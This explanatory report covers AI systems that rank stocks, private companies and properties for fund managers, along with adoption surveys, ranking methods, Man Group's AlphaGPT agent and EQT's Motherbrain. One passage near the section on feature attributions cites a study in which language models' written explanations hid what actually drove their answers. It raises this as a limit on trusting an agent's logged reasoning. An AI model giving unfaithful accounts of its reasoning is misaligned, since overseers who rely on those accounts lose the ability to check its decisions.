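# AI systems that propose investments: how asset managers use them and where human oversight fails

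## What an investment-idea recommender does and who works with it

An investment-idea recommender is software that scores possible investments and gives a ranked list to a portfolio manager, the person who decides what a fund buys and sells and is responsible for the result. The manager chooses which ideas to use, and the software places no orders. Firms that invest other people's savings use recommenders mostly to pick shares on stock exchanges, and some use them to look for whole companies or buildings to buy.

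*Recommender Systems in Financial Trading* (2024), a book chapter on how investment firms use investment-idea recommenders, traces them to the expert systems of the 1980s, which applied rules used by human specialists, and to a stock-picking adviser that Liu and Lee described in Hong Kong in 1997. Outside software companies began offering such systems to investors around 2010. Some newer ones use deep learning, in which a program with many layers of adjustable numbers finds its own patterns in past data. Unlike a rule-based program, a deep-learning model cannot easily show the steps that led to a suggestion, which matters to a person who has to answer for it.

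### The people around the model

In finance, the "buy side" means firms that invest money, such as fund managers, hedge funds and pension funds. Some invest their own capital, but most of the money belongs to clients, such as workers paying into a pension, households with a savings plan or a university with an endowment. The clients take the gains and losses, and the firm earns a fee, usually a percentage of the money it manages.

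A mandate states in writing what a fund may hold and how much risk it may take. One mandate might allow only European shares, cap any single company at 5% of the fund and forbid borrowing. A mandate also limits what a recommender can usefully score. The chapter follows an imaginary manager of Asian and European shares, who first excludes companies that are too small or whose shares trade too thinly. Her mandate lets her sell short, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price, so she must also check which shares she can borrow.

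Analysts supply the ideas. Each follows a group of companies, forecasts their earnings and argues for buying or selling. Many firms ask analysts to state how confident they are in each idea, and portfolio managers keep some record of how earlier ideas turned out, often just a spreadsheet. The portfolio manager compares the new ideas with one another and with what the fund already owns. Many firms also have an investment committee of senior staff. For listed shares, the committee usually sets the broad strategy and doesn't decide individual trades, but it votes on the purchase of a whole company or an office block.

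The risk team measures how much the portfolio could lose and whether too much of it hangs on one event. Compliance staff check trades against the law and the mandate, largely with software. The trader comes last, and works out how to fill the order at a decent price. In a big firm these are separate departments that can contradict the portfolio manager. A small firm may have the same few people doing all of it, and small firms are common: a third of the respondents to the survey behind ESMA's *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026) had ten staff or fewer. (ESMA is the European Securities and Markets Authority, the EU's markets regulator.)

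### What the model contributes

A recommender does part of an analyst's job, and *Recommender Systems in Financial Trading* calls it a "virtual" analyst. A portfolio manager may choose among 1,000 to 5,000 securities but hold a hundred or fewer. A team of five can't study that many securities closely, so the software gives each one a conviction score and ranks them by it. Beside each name, the manager may also see how often the algorithm's calls on that stock were right over the past 10, 50 or 100 days.

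The list seldom includes an explicit instruction to buy or sell. The model ranks the stocks only against each other, so in a falling market every stock on the list may lose money. The manager either reads the suggestions herself or loads them into other software, for instance to estimate the portfolio's risk if she followed them.

Execution algorithms differ from idea recommenders, though both are often called "algorithmic trading". An execution algorithm starts with an order somebody has already decided on, such as buying 200,000 shares by the close of the day. It splits the order into small pieces so that the buying does not drive up the price. It does not evaluate whether the shares are worth owning.

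A recommender also differs from a model that runs a fund alone. In the summer of 2026, the company Ai Funds launched an exchange-traded fund (one whose own shares trade on a stock exchange) and gave control of the portfolio to its in-house agent, BAILA. Its chief executive, Tal Schwartz, told The Daily Upside, in *From Research Assistant to Portfolio Manager*, that most of what the industry sells as AI-powered is only AI-assisted: "The AI suggests and a human decides." Schwartz is promoting his own product, but the distinction is sound.

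It is hard to tell from a fund's documents whether a model recommends investments or decides them. For *Artificial intelligence in EU investment funds* (2025), staff at the regulator ESMA sorted funds by whether AI was the main driver of investment decisions, using only the managers' own documents. They classed as model-driven a fund whose manager promised growth "primarily through a proprietary quantitative stock scoring model", but not one whose manager described using machine learning techniques "to help identify stocks". Both funds score stocks, but they differ in who may reject the result. A prospectus (the legal document that describes a fund to investors) often leaves that vague, and ESMA acknowledged that its sorting was partly subjective.

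### Who has the last word

Firms delegate to models to one of three degrees, which differ most clearly in what happens if the human does nothing.

At the lowest degree of automation, the model supplies information, such as a summary of an earnings call or a forecast of a company's sales, and the portfolio manager forms the idea herself. If she ignores the output, it has no effect. At the middle degree, the model proposes a stock, perhaps with a suggested position size, and no order goes out until she approves it. Recommenders normally work this way. At the highest degree, the model places orders automatically while staff watch, and each trade goes ahead unless they halt it.

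Descriptions of real systems blur the distinction between approving trades and watching them. A firm may report that its model proposes trades which the manager "can override". If those trades go ahead unless she objects, she is watching rather than approving. A manager who stops reading proposals before approving them also lets the model act on its own in practice, even though the code hasn't changed.

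Regulators speak of a human "in the loop" or "out of the loop". In its 2026 survey, ESMA classed 5% of the reported uses of AI as "human out of the loop". That figure covers every kind of use, from translation to customer chatbots, so it cannot be used to estimate how many portfolios are run without a human.

### Four measures of performance

Return against a benchmark is the fund's return minus the return of an index that the client could have bought cheaply instead. A fund that earns 9% while its index earns 7% is 2 percentage points ahead. This comparison can change which funds look better. ESMA found that between mid-2021 and mid-2024, EU equity funds that declared using AI returned an average of 1.11% a quarter after costs, against 0.70% for other equity funds. Alpha, the return left after adjusting for risk and the fund's benchmark, was −0.37% for the AI funds and −0.35% for the others.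 Neither difference was statistically significant, and the alpha figure for AI funds was based on only 35 funds.

The hit rate is the share of recommendations that beat the benchmark, so 54 out of 100 gives 54%. It doesn't measure how much each one beat or trailed the benchmark by. If the 54 winners each beat the benchmark by 1% and the 46 losers each trailed it by 2%, a manager who bought all 100 in equal amounts would trail the benchmark by 0.38% despite the 54% hit rate.

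The Sharpe ratio measures return relative to risk. It is the average yearly return above the risk-free rate (what safe government bills pay), divided by the volatility of that return, which is how much a year's result typically differs from the average. With a 10% average return, a 4% risk-free rate and 12% volatility, the ratio is (10 − 4) / 12, or 0.5.

Drawdown is the fall in a portfolio's value from its last peak. A fund that drops from €120 million to €90 million has a drawdown of 25%, and it then needs a gain of 33% to return to its peak.

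### How many firms use such systems

Counts from 2025 and 2026 range from a third of one per cent to nearly 90 per cent, and none is specifically of recommenders. Much of the spread comes from researchers counting different units.

Mercer, a consultancy that helps investors choose asset managers, surveyed 131 asset management firms in February 2026 and published the results in *AI is boosting asset managers' investment operations* (2026). AI was part of at least one investment process at 55% of the firms, another 27% were running a pilot, and 18% were not yet doing either. Because the survey counted firms, one with two hundred funds is included in the 55% even if only a single team uses AI. The most common uses, according to Mercer's *Moving Beyond the AI Pitch*, were generating ideas, processing outside data and looking for market signals. Far fewer managers used AI to construct portfolios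 or execute trades.

ESMA counted only funds whose managers had disclosed their use of AI in writing. Its staff searched 825,000 regulatory and marketing documents from 44,000 current and past EU funds for the phrases "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" in 22 languages. They then read the passages to exclude funds that only buy shares in AI companies. That left 145 funds, of which 106 were on the market in early 2024. Those 106 held about €13 billion, roughly 0.1% of the assets in the EU's main class of retail funds. AI appeared to be the main driver of decisions in about 30% of the 145. ESMA also cites a similar search by Praxmarer and Simon, which found 103 funds among 44,582 in the United States.

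A keyword match alone doesn't show that a fund uses AI, so reading the prospectuses matters as much as searching them. Wong (2025) searched the prospectuses of 87,090 equity funds with a longer list of terms, and 16,529 contained at least one. That is 19%, about sixty times ESMA's share, but Wong treated the search only as a first step before further checks.

The fund-research company Morningstar looked for strategies that use AI as a core part of how they invest. Its report *How Active Fund Managers Are Using Generative AI* covered about 3,200 strategies that it rates and found meaningful integration at fewer than 20 firms. Most had been quantitative investors for decades, including BlackRock, AQR and Goldman Sachs. The number of firms understates how widely AI is used, because a team that builds AI into its research tends to apply it to every strategy it runs. Most of these strategies invest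 in shares, where data is plentiful and there are thousands of securities to rank.

Survey results also depend on who answers. *The use of AI by financial market participants in France* (2026), from the French market regulator AMF, reports that nearly 86% of the 21 management companies that responded use AI or intend to within a year. By the same broad measure, the Dutch regulator's figure for fund managers was 62%. AFM's *AI in the Dutch asset management sector* (2026) lists collecting information and analysing data as the main uses. Its headline figure of 53% for "asset managers" also covers trading platforms and firms that trade for their own account. In ESMA's wider survey, 53% of investment firms and investment managers had no AI use case, even in development. Size explains much of this. Across all the sectors surveyed, 96% of large firms used AI or planned to, while 65% of firms with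 ten staff or fewer had no use case at all. Of the 836 uses that respondents listed, 19 concerned portfolio optimisation. One French company described to AMF a tool that closely fits the definition of a recommender. It searches many data sources each day and lists start-ups that match the investor's criteria.

Some managers overstate their use of AI, which further distorts the picture. Morningstar's analysts reviewed more than 300 asset management firms, nearly all of which claimed to use AI in some form. They attributed the gap between claims and practice to the lack of a regulatory definition, the marketing value of the label, and "AI washing", or presenting basic automation as AI. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission charged two investment advisers with making false and misleading statements about their use of AI. ESMA, by contrast, judged AI washing in EU funds to be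 contained. Both views can be right, since managers have reason to be more careful in a regulated fund document than in a sales meeting. Even so, a third of the funds that disclosed AI use had the term in their name, and AI primarily determined the strategy in only about half of those.

ESMA's method also undercounts recommenders. Its staff concluded that managers' fund documents largely omit tools that help with intermediate steps and have no automatic effect on the portfolio. A recommender whose list goes to a human is such a tool, so the document counts will miss most recommenders. The surveys count them together with chatbots that summarise reports.

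The closest thing to a direct count of managers whose AI proposes decisions comes from a 2024 Mercer survey. InvestmentNews reported that 54% of the 150 managers surveyed were already using AI in their strategies or research. Among the teams that had integrated it, according to Money Management's *‘How, not if’ for AI usage by fund managers*, more than half said AI informed the final decision, and a fifth said it proposed decisions they could override. A fifth of 54% is about 11%, or one manager in nine. This is a rough figure based on managers' own accounts, and it probably includes some whose "proposals" are only research summaries. It can't be updated from Mercer's 2026 survey, in which 68% of firms used AI as a partner for insight and analysis and 5% gave it autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over recommendations or trades (Mercer's companion article has 69% and 6%), because a model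 that proposes a decision and then waits for a person to respond could fall under either answer.

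## How a deep-learning model ranks securities to buy

A deep-learning model ranks shares by scoring every company on a list with the same calculation and then sorting the companies by score. Its developers choose the companies, the facts about them that the model uses, and what counts as success. They then train the model, a neural network, until its scores on past data roughly match what happened next.

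### The companies and the data

The universe is the set of securities that the model may score. The mandate sets its outer limits, and developers usually narrow it further. For example, *Artificial Intelligence Asset Pricing Models* (Kelly, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2025) uses monthly data on US shares from 1963 to 2022, but excludes the very smallest companies and any monthly record missing more than a third of its data.

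The universe of stocks also has to match the date. Today's S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies, includes many that joined because their shares had risen, so a model trained on the full history of today's members would train mostly on winners. In the preprint *Does Regime-Gated Attention Help Stock Return Prediction?*, which compares several kinds of model on these shares, Sarkar (2026) included each stock only from the day it joined the index. The data still lacked companies that had since left, which Sarkar acknowledges.

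The model takes in a row of numbers for each company. Prices and trading volumes give recent returns, volatility and a measure of how easily the shares trade. The company's accounts give profitability, debt and the ratio of book value to market value. Some asset managers add data they buy, such as card-spending totals or web traffic.

The model must use only numbers that an investor could have had on the date in question. A company that closes its books on 31 December may not publish them until March, so a test that uses the figures in January relies on information nobody outside the company had. *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning* (Gu, Kelly and Xiu, 2020), the usual starting point for work on neural networks and US stocks, uses quarterly accounts only after a delay of at least four months and annual accounts only after at least six.

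Raw values often make poor inputs because they can fall far outside the range of the training data. For Nvidia, Sarkar found that inputs stated in dollars or as running totals lay on average 14 standard deviations from their training-period mean, while ratios and returns lay 0.75 away. Many developers keep only each company's rank. Kelly and colleagues converted each of 132 characteristics into a rank between −0.5 and 0.5 every month and replaced missing values with zero, the middle rank. A company with a missing debt figure is therefore treated as if its debt were typical, and the final score doesn't show that the figure was missing.

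Turning text into numbers requires a language model. The simplest output is a label, such as positive or negative. A richer output is an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that encodes a text's content so that similar texts have similar lists. *The New Quant* (2025), a survey of language models in trading, lists several others, including events linked to the companies involved, financial ratios computed from filings, and features of the speaker's voice.

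### What the model predicts

The target is the outcome to predict. For a monthly ranking, a common choice is

yᵢ = rᵢ − r̄

where rᵢ is the return of stock i over the next month and r̄ is the average return across the universe. A stock that gains 3% in a month when the average stock gains 2% has a target of 1%. Subtracting the average removes the direction of the whole market.

Developers predict returns rather than prices because prices are hard to compare. A €400 share isn't necessarily a better investment than a €40 one, but a 5% gain means the same for both. Another reason is that the average and spread of returns stay roughly stable over time, while those of prices do not (*Forecast Accuracy Is Not Trading Profit*, 2026).

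### The network, the loss and the training

On each date, the model computes a score for every stock:

sᵢ = f(xᵢ; θ)

Here xᵢ is the row of inputs for stock i, f is the network, and θ stands for all its adjustable numbers, or weights. The weights are the same for every company, so two companies with identical inputs get identical scores.

*Deep Learning* (Bilokon and Simonian, 2025) describes the basic design, a feed-forward network. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the inputs by its weights, adds up the products and passes the total through a simple function. The next layer does the same with the first layer's results, and the last layer gives the score. Stacking layers lets the network represent combinations of inputs. For example, one unit might give a high value only when a company's shares are cheap and its profits are rising, which a weighted sum of the two facts can't isolate.

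Training needs a loss function, which measures how far the scores are from the outcomes. The most common is the average squared error, the mean of (yᵢ − sᵢ)² over all stocks and dates. It has a drawback for ranking, because one share that doubles in a month can outweigh hundreds of ordinary ones. A portfolio manager mainly needs the order to be right. Burges and colleagues, in *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent* (2005), proposed a loss that compares stocks two at a time (their own examples were web pages):

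L = Σ ln(1 + exp(sⱼ − sᵢ))

The sum runs over all pairs in which stock i went on to beat stock j. A pair adds 0.31 to the loss if the model scored the winner one point higher than the loser, 0.69 if it scored them equally, and 1.31 if it scored the winner one point lower. The loss does not depend on how much the winner beat the loser by.

Kelly and colleagues instead used a network that outputs portfolio weights. Training minimises the average of (1 − p)², where p is the portfolio's return for the month. That average is smallest for a portfolio with a high return relative to its volatility. The weights are harder to read as a list of investment ideas, because a stock may get a large weight for offsetting another stock's risk rather than for its own good prospects.

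Training starts from random weights, whatever the loss. The program computes the loss on past data, works backwards through the layers to find how each weight affected it, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. It repeats this many times and usually stops when the loss on a separate, later period no longer falls. Different starting weights give somewhat different rankings, so Kelly and colleagues trained their transformer ten times and averaged the results.

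Firms retrain their models because markets change. Gu, Kelly and Xiu refitted theirs once a year on a growing history. Kelly and colleagues refitted theirs every month on the latest 60 months, which drops old patterns sooner but leaves less data to train on. Retraining is awkward for the person reading the list, since a stock can jump 200 places only because the weights changed, with no news about the company.

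The last step ranks the securities by score and removes any that the mandate forbids. Small changes in score can move stocks in and out of the top group every week, and each trade the fund makes in response costs money. To reduce this trading, Sarkar tested buying a stock when it reaches the top 20% of the ranking and holding it until it drops out of the top half, with the reverse rule for stocks sold short. Trading fell by almost half, and the Sharpe ratio after costs rose from 0.29 to 0.37.

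### How often a useful model is right

Gu, Kelly and Xiu used data on almost 30,000 US stocks from 1957 to 2016. They trained their models on the first 18 years, used the next 12 to choose settings, and tested the models on the 30 years from 1987. They measured performance by out-of-sample R², the percentage by which a model's squared errors are smaller than those from forecasting zero for every stock.

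The best network, with three hidden layers between inputs and score, had a monthly R² of 0.40%. Deeper networks did no better. A linear regression on three well-known characteristics had an R² of 0.16%, and an ordinary regression on all of the roughly 900 inputs had −3.46%, which is worse than forecasting zero. Despite the low R² values, a simulated portfolio that bought the top tenth of stocks by a network's forecast and sold short the bottom tenth, giving larger companies more weight, had a Sharpe ratio of 1.35 before trading costs.

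An R² of 0.40% corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.06 (the square root of 0.004) between forecasts and returns. Investors call this correlation the information coefficient, or IC. It is 1 when forecasts are perfectly correlated with the returns that follow and 0 when they are uncorrelated. Many researchers compute it from ranks so that a few extreme returns don't dominate the result.

Suppose a model has an IC of 0.05, and scores and returns both follow normal distributions. For two stocks picked at random, the chance that the one with the higher score earns the higher return is 1/2 + arcsin(0.05)/π, or 51.6%.

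Picks from the top of the list do a little better. The average score in the top tenth is 1.755 standard deviations above the mean. Multiplying by 0.05 gives an expected return 0.088 standard deviations above that of the average stock. If returns are normally distributed, a stock with that expected return beats the average stock 53.5% of the time. So when a portfolio manager picks only from the top tenth of a useful model's list, 46 or 47 of every 100 picks will do worse than the average stock.

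The model is most useful when a manager buys many of its picks. If a stock's monthly return typically differs from the average by 10%, a pick from the model's top tenth beats the average stock by an expected 0.88 percentage points a month, which is small compared with the 10% swings of a single stock. Across 100 such picks, most of the swings cancel. If the picks were independent, the group would beat the average in about 81% of months, compared with 58% for a group of five. Real stocks move together, so holding more of them helps less than these figures suggest, but a manager who buys only her favourite few picks still loses most of the model's benefit.

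For the same reason, no single pick shows whether the model works. It takes about 800 independent picks to separate a true hit rate of 53.5% from a coin toss by two standard errors, which is more than 13 years at five picks a month.

### What newer models have added

Transformers, the networks behind modern language models, are distinguished by attention, which lets the calculation for one item draw on the others. Kelly and colleagues applied attention across companies. Their network measures how similar each pair of companies' characteristics are, then blends data from similar companies into each company's own data. For example, a company's ratio of book value to market value is a noisy guide to its future return, and the ratios of similar companies can make that guide more accurate.

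The study compared the transformer with simpler models in simulated portfolios, retraining each model monthly. The second column of Sharpe ratios covers only the years after 2002.

| Model | 1968–2022 | After 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard six-factor model | 1.05 | 0.80 |
| Linear model, 132 inputs | 3.60 | 2.03 |
| Network using each company's own data | 4.31 | 3.07 |
| Transformer sharing data across companies | 4.57 | 3.37 |

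Most of the improvement over the six-factor model comes from adding more inputs, and a smaller part comes from attention. Investors should not expect to achieve ratios this high. Kelly and colleagues think much of the performance probably comes from shares that are hard to trade, and results for the full universe closely resemble those for the smallest companies alone. Among the very largest companies, the transformer's ratio was much lower, at 1.84, but the other machine-learning models' ratios were only 1.05 to 1.18, so attention helped most in the shares that a big fund can buy.

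Sarkar's results are much less encouraging. In one-month-ahead predictions for S&P 500 stocks between 2016 and 2022, a transformer had a rank IC of 0.032, compared with 0.034 for a decision-tree method and 0.030 for a penalised linear regression. Before opening the 2023 to 2025 data, Sarkar wrote down which system and hypotheses to test. That system, an equal-weight combination of simpler models and two price-reversal rules, had a rank IC of 0.0003 on the new data, which is indistinguishable from zero. The transformer's fell to −0.018.

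A version that predicted five trading days ahead did better, with a rank IC of 0.017 and a Sharpe ratio of 0.34 after costs. By the arithmetic above, that rank IC implies a hit rate of just over 51% for picks in the top tenth. The five-day version was only a secondary test, and the one-month version had looked clearly better in the earlier data.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to because they tested different things. Sarkar's transformer applied attention to the past 20 days of a single stock, while Kelly and colleagues applied it across companies, which they credit for their gain. Sarkar used only daily prices and volumes, without company accounts, but deducted trading costs and fixed the main test in advance, which is closest to the conditions a manager faces. Attention across companies seems promising, but its value in live portfolios is still unproven. Low trading costs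 matter as much as a good ranking, because *Forecast Accuracy Is Not Trading Profit* reports that a model can rank stocks well on average and still lose money after costs.

Some researchers have tried models pretrained on many kinds of time series, hoping that the training would carry over to stocks. AI Street's *Beyond Text*, a newsletter summary of a study comparing these models with decision trees, reports that the off-the-shelf models did much worse on stocks. The same designs did far better when the researchers trained them from scratch on financial data, and one had a simulated Sharpe ratio of 5.42. That figure deserves at least as much caution as the 4.57 above.

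*The Information Content of News Embeddings* (He, 2026) broke language models' embeddings of news stories into parts to see which ones predicted returns. Over short horizons, most of the predictive power came from the type of event in the story. A simpler forecast, the average past return after news of that type, beat the forecasts from the full embeddings.

Over longer horizons, much of the predictive power came from company information already present in older coverage. With the language model Llama-2, even news more than three years old predicted returns. The market is very unlikely to take that long to react to news, so embeddings seem partly to identify what sort of company a story is about, which a manager may already know from other data. *Exploring the Synergy of Quantitative Factors and Newsflow Representations* (2025) combined news with conventional inputs and found that training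 the language model further on the prediction task had inconsistent effects.

Tests of language models also risk look-ahead bias, because the models' training text may include the outcomes they are asked to predict. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) therefore treats only 2024 as a clean test period for a model whose training data ended in December 2023.

### Agents that write the scoring rule

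In the systems above, people design the inputs and a network finds the formula. In a second kind of generator, a language model does the researcher's work. It proposes a hypothesis in words, writes a program that turns the hypothesis into a score for every stock, and tests the program on past data. Software that carries out steps like these with little human intervention is called an AI agent. Here the agent produces a signal, which is a rule for scoring stocks that the firm can combine with other rules.

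Man Group, a hedge fund company that manages $214 billion, built the best-known example. Bloomberg Law's *Man Group Says Agentic AI Is Now Devising Quant Trading Signals* reported in July 2025 that the company's quantitative share-picking unit, Man Numeric, had begun using a system called AlphaGPT, which finds ideas in data, codes them, and then tests them. Ziang Fang, a senior portfolio manager at Man Numeric, said in AI Street's *Inside Man Group’s AlphaGPT* that the firm built the system on existing commercial models rather than training its own. *Alpha-GPT*, by Wang, Yuan and colleagues, describes an unrelated academic system that relies on a researcher working interactively with the model.

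In Fang's account of the review, AlphaGPT must state its hypothesis and the economic reason for it before the test, and may not change them afterwards. If a signal predicts the opposite of the hypothesis, nobody may reverse the signal and keep it. The same rule applies to human researchers. Developers read the code line by line. The investment committee then applies its thresholds, and a signal that passes goes into live trading, where staff compare its results with the research. Gary Collier, Man Group's chief technology officer, also told a conference that human committees vet the agents' ideas, according to WatersTechnology's *Man Group sees alpha-generating strategies from agentic AI*.

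It is less clear when people first get involved. AI Street reports that the system proposes, codes and tests a signal before any human sees the output. Fang said in the same interview that humans stay in the loop throughout and review every step. Both can be true if staff review the steps afterwards in AlphaGPT's log, but then they would not be directing the work as it happens.

All of these accounts rely on statements by Man Group's own staff, including the claims that AlphaGPT produces viable ideas in minutes where people take days, that it came up with ideas the researchers had missed, and that a reader couldn't tell its signals from human ones. Hedgeweek's *Man Group deploys agentic AI for quant signal discovery*, citing Bloomberg, adds Fang's statement that several dozen of AlphaGPT's signals have been approved for live trading.

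Approval means that a signal met the firm's standards, mostly on past data, and doesn't show that it made money. In the interview, Fang gave neither live returns nor the number of ideas that failed. If 40 approvals came from 10,000 candidates rather than 60, luck alone could account for many of them.

Man Numeric's committee approves a rule once, and the rule then scores stocks day after day, whereas a portfolio manager with a recommender reviews individual stocks and rarely examines the rule behind them. The committee's approach has an advantage because reviewers can object to specific points in a written hypothesis and readable code, which they can't do with millions of network weights.

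Research from outside the industry offers some support. Koijen and Levy (2026) report in *Assessing the Benefits of Optimized Agentic AI Systems for Asset Pricing* that their AI-based method was more efficient than traditional machine learning and produced rules that people can read. However, those rules explain price movements, which is easier than forecasting them. In *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, Gong (2026) expects agents to remain supervised assistants inside human decision processes in the near term, which fits Man Group's description of its own agents.

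### What comes with the score

A recommender usually shows a conviction score as well as a rank. The score is sometimes on a scale from 1 to 100, which is easy to misread as a probability. A score of 95 normally means only that the stock ranks above 95% of the stocks the model covers. With an information coefficient (IC) of 0.05, that stock's chance of beating the average stock is below 55%.

The track record beside a stock might show seven correct calls out of the last ten. Random guessing would do at least that well 17% of the time, so about 170 of 1,000 stocks would show a record that good by luck alone. Even with 100 calls, the hit rate has a standard error of 5 percentage points, which is larger than the edge the manager hopes to find. If the model makes a new one-month forecast every day, the calls overlap and provide even less information. A record pooled across all the stocks the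 model scores is far more useful than a record for one stock.

The third item is a feature attribution, which divides a score among the inputs. The best-known method is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). It uses a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. It adds the inputs to the calculation one at a time, records how much each one changes the score, and averages each input's changes over every possible order, though in practice it approximates this average. These averages are the inputs' contributions, and they add up exactly to the difference between this stock's score and a reference score, usually the average score.

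Suppose the model forecasts that a stock will beat the average by 0.8% next month. SHAP might attribute 0.5 percentage points to recent price gains, 0.4 to a low valuation and 0.2 to news, and subtract 0.3 for high volatility. The manager can then check each factor. If the low valuation comes from an accounting error, or the news concerns a company with a similar name, she has a sound reason to reject the idea.

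SHAP divides a score among the inputs whether or not the score predicts returns, so the attribution can persuade a reviewer without improving the forecast. If it credits low valuation, it shows that this network adds to the score when valuation is low, not that low valuation causes higher returns. When two inputs carry nearly the same information, such as returns over six months and over seven, SHAP may split the credit between them almost arbitrarily, so an input with a small contribution may still be important. The contributions also depend on which securities serve as the reference. A bank's low valuation may contribute nothing when compared with other banks, but look like the main reason to buy when compared with the whole market.

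Newer models make attributions harder to use. No single number in a news embedding has a plain meaning, so the method can at best report a total for "news". In a transformer that shares data across companies, part of a stock's score comes from other companies' figures, which an explanation that lists only the stock's own inputs leaves out. Fang told AI Street that AlphaGPT's log gives "full transparency" because the agent records why it made each choice, but written reasons can also omit what influenced a choice. Turpin and colleagues, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), rearranged the examples in their prompts so that the correct answer was always option A. The models shifted towards option A on new questions, and their written explanations almost never mentioned the pattern.

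## How models propose whole companies and properties to buy

Models can also rank private companies and buildings, but they have less data than for listed shares, and a mistake is harder to undo. A fund can usually sell a listed share within days, but it may need months to find a buyer for a company or an office block, which it normally expects to hold for years.

Private-equity firms buy stakes in companies, mostly ones not listed on a stock exchange, and aim to sell those stakes later at a profit. Venture capital goes to young companies and growth capital to established ones that are expanding. In a leveraged buyout, the firm buys control of a mature company largely with borrowed money.

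An exchange produces prices for thousands of shares every day, but a start-up may have a new price only when it raises money. Neighbouring office blocks may have very different tenants and repair bills, so the sale of one is only a rough guide to the value of the other. An investment's outcome also takes years to appear. A developer who trains a model only on completed investments has to use companies bought under older market conditions. Including recent examples means relying on an early sign of success, such as another round of funding.

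The seller may also know more than the buyer. Suppose a buyer's model values 100 houses worth $300,000 each. It sets half of the offers $15,000 too high and half $15,000 too low, so its average error is zero. If the owners know what their houses are worth, only those who are offered too much accept. The buyer gets 50 houses and overpays by 5% for each. Economists call this adverse selection. It affects company purchases too, because founders who expect a bad year have a reason to raise money before it appears in the figures.

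### How EQT's Motherbrain ranks companies

Deal sourcing is the search for companies to buy. Funds spend 75% of their time on deal sourcing and due diligence (the detailed checks before a purchase), according to *AI for Investment* (Rasouli, Chiruvolu and Risheh, 2023). The paper urges funds to build their own AI platforms, and one of its examples is Motherbrain, the in-house platform of the Swedish investment firm EQT.

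*Beyond Gut Feel* (Cao, Halvardsson and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that Motherbrain's research team designed to rank venture and growth investments. The team trained the model, a transformer, on 16 monthly series for each company, covering two years. The series include the money the company has raised, its estimated valuation, its headcount, visits to its website and mentions on about 3,700 news sites, but not its revenue or profit.

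Four of the series describe the company's existing investors, including the returns they made on earlier deals. These series help when a company publishes no accounts, because those investors may have seen figures that EQT has not. However, they make the model more likely to propose companies that successful funds have already found, and EQT is likely to face more competition and a higher price for these companies.

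The researchers had to fill many gaps in the data. Where a valuation was missing, they used the total funding the company had raised, which can be far too low. For example, a start-up that sells a fifth of its shares for $10 million is valued at $50 million, but this method would value it at $10 million if it had raised no other money. Where a funding figure was missing, they used the previous month's figure or zero, and they marked any remaining gaps with −1.

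The model's definition of success comes from EQT's own staff. Investment professionals regularly give companies a status such as "reach-out", "negotiating" or "out-of-scope", and the researchers sorted these into good and bad. This gave them labels for tens of thousands of companies without having to wait years for the companies to be sold. But the model therefore predicts which companies EQT's staff would rate well, not which ones make money. If the staff wrongly dismiss a certain kind of company, the model learns to rank it low too. And if they see the model's ranking before they rate a company, the next set of labels will partly reflect that ranking.

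On companies held back for testing, the model's precision, the share of flagged companies that had a good label, was 86% for venture capital and 83% for growth capital. The best of the three simpler networks had 74% and 79%. Cao and colleagues gave priority to precision because a false alarm wastes due diligence or leads to a bad investment, while a missed company costs only the profit it would have made. That reasoning is weaker for venture capital, where a few very large gains often provide most of a fund's profit, so missing one such company can cost more than many wasted reviews.

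Deal teams also search for companies that resemble one they already like. Researchers at EQT and elsewhere built *CompanyKG* (2023), a graph for measuring how similar companies are. The graph represents companies as points and the various relationships between them as links, so a search can start at one company and return its closest neighbours. A team that loses an auction for a software company could use the results to find others to approach.

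The status terms show that after a company appears on the list, staff review it, decide whether to follow or contact it, and may then negotiate. The company normally shares its confidential accounts only after contact, so the first ranking lacks some of the most important information about its value. Rasouli and colleagues describe platforms that go on to watch a target for events such as a new senior executive or a funding round, alert the team when it may be time to buy, and can give the investment committee a score. They write that such platforms have already led to many successful deals, but report no returns to support this.

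Cao and colleagues see less use for models in leveraged buyouts. Buyout specialists make fewer purchases and already closely follow the mature companies in a few industries, so they learn less from a ranking based on public data.

### What share of the list is worth buying

Even an accurate model can produce a list of mostly poor investments if good ones are rare. Suppose that 10,000 companies fit a fund's criteria and 1% of them, or 100, are good investments. A model finds 80% of the good ones and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900. Its list has 80 good companies and 495 others, so about 14% of the companies on it are good investments. The list is still useful, because only 1% of companies picked at random would be good. But a deal team that bought companies just because they were on the list would be wrong about six times out of seven.

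Reducing false alarms improves the list far more than finding every good company. If the model found all 100 good companies but still flagged 5% of the other companies, 17% of the list would be worth buying. If it still found only 80 but flagged just 1% of the others, 45% of the list would be.

For the same reason, a precision figure means little without the share of good companies in the test set. If half the companies in the test set were good, the model in this example would have a precision of 94%. Cao and colleagues do not report the share of good labels in their data, so readers cannot apply their 86% precision to a wider market. To reach 86% among the 10,000 companies, a model that found 80 of the 100 good ones could wrongly flag only 13 of the other 9,900.

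The definition of success also changes the result. *DIALECTIC* (2026), a paper on evaluating start-ups with several AI agents, compares earlier prediction studies. Antretter and colleagues (2019) predicted whether companies would survive for five years, and 80% of the companies their model picked survived. Żbikowski and Antosiuk (2021) counted only companies that were acquired, went public or reached a Series B funding round, usually the second large one. Of the companies their model picked, 57% met this definition, and the model found 34% of all the successes.

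A model can be accurate overall and still be poor at finding the rare companies that investors want. Arroyo and colleagues (2019) predicted what would happen to companies over three years, and their model was right 82% of the time. It correctly identified 95% of the companies to which nothing notable happened, but only 3% of those that another firm acquired.

### Comparing models with venture investors

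These studies compare predictions with outcomes, so they do not show whether a model chooses better than a venture investor. To test that, researchers would have to let both choose from the same companies, with the information available at the time, and then follow the companies for years, including those that neither chose.

Cao and colleagues made a rougher comparison. They drew random portfolios from companies with good labels and counted how many each model predicted would succeed, repeating this 100 times for each portfolio size. They compared the results with the success rates of five venture funds and a published success rate of 86.3% for growth investments. Their transformer scored higher than both.

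This does not show that the model would invest better than those funds. Every company in the simulated portfolios was already labelled good, so a model that predicted success for every company would have scored 100%. The simulation measures how many good companies a model recognises, while a fund's success rate also reflects the bad companies it bought. Cao and colleagues call the comparison rough and note that real funds cannot invest in every attractive company, for example because the founders may prefer another investor.

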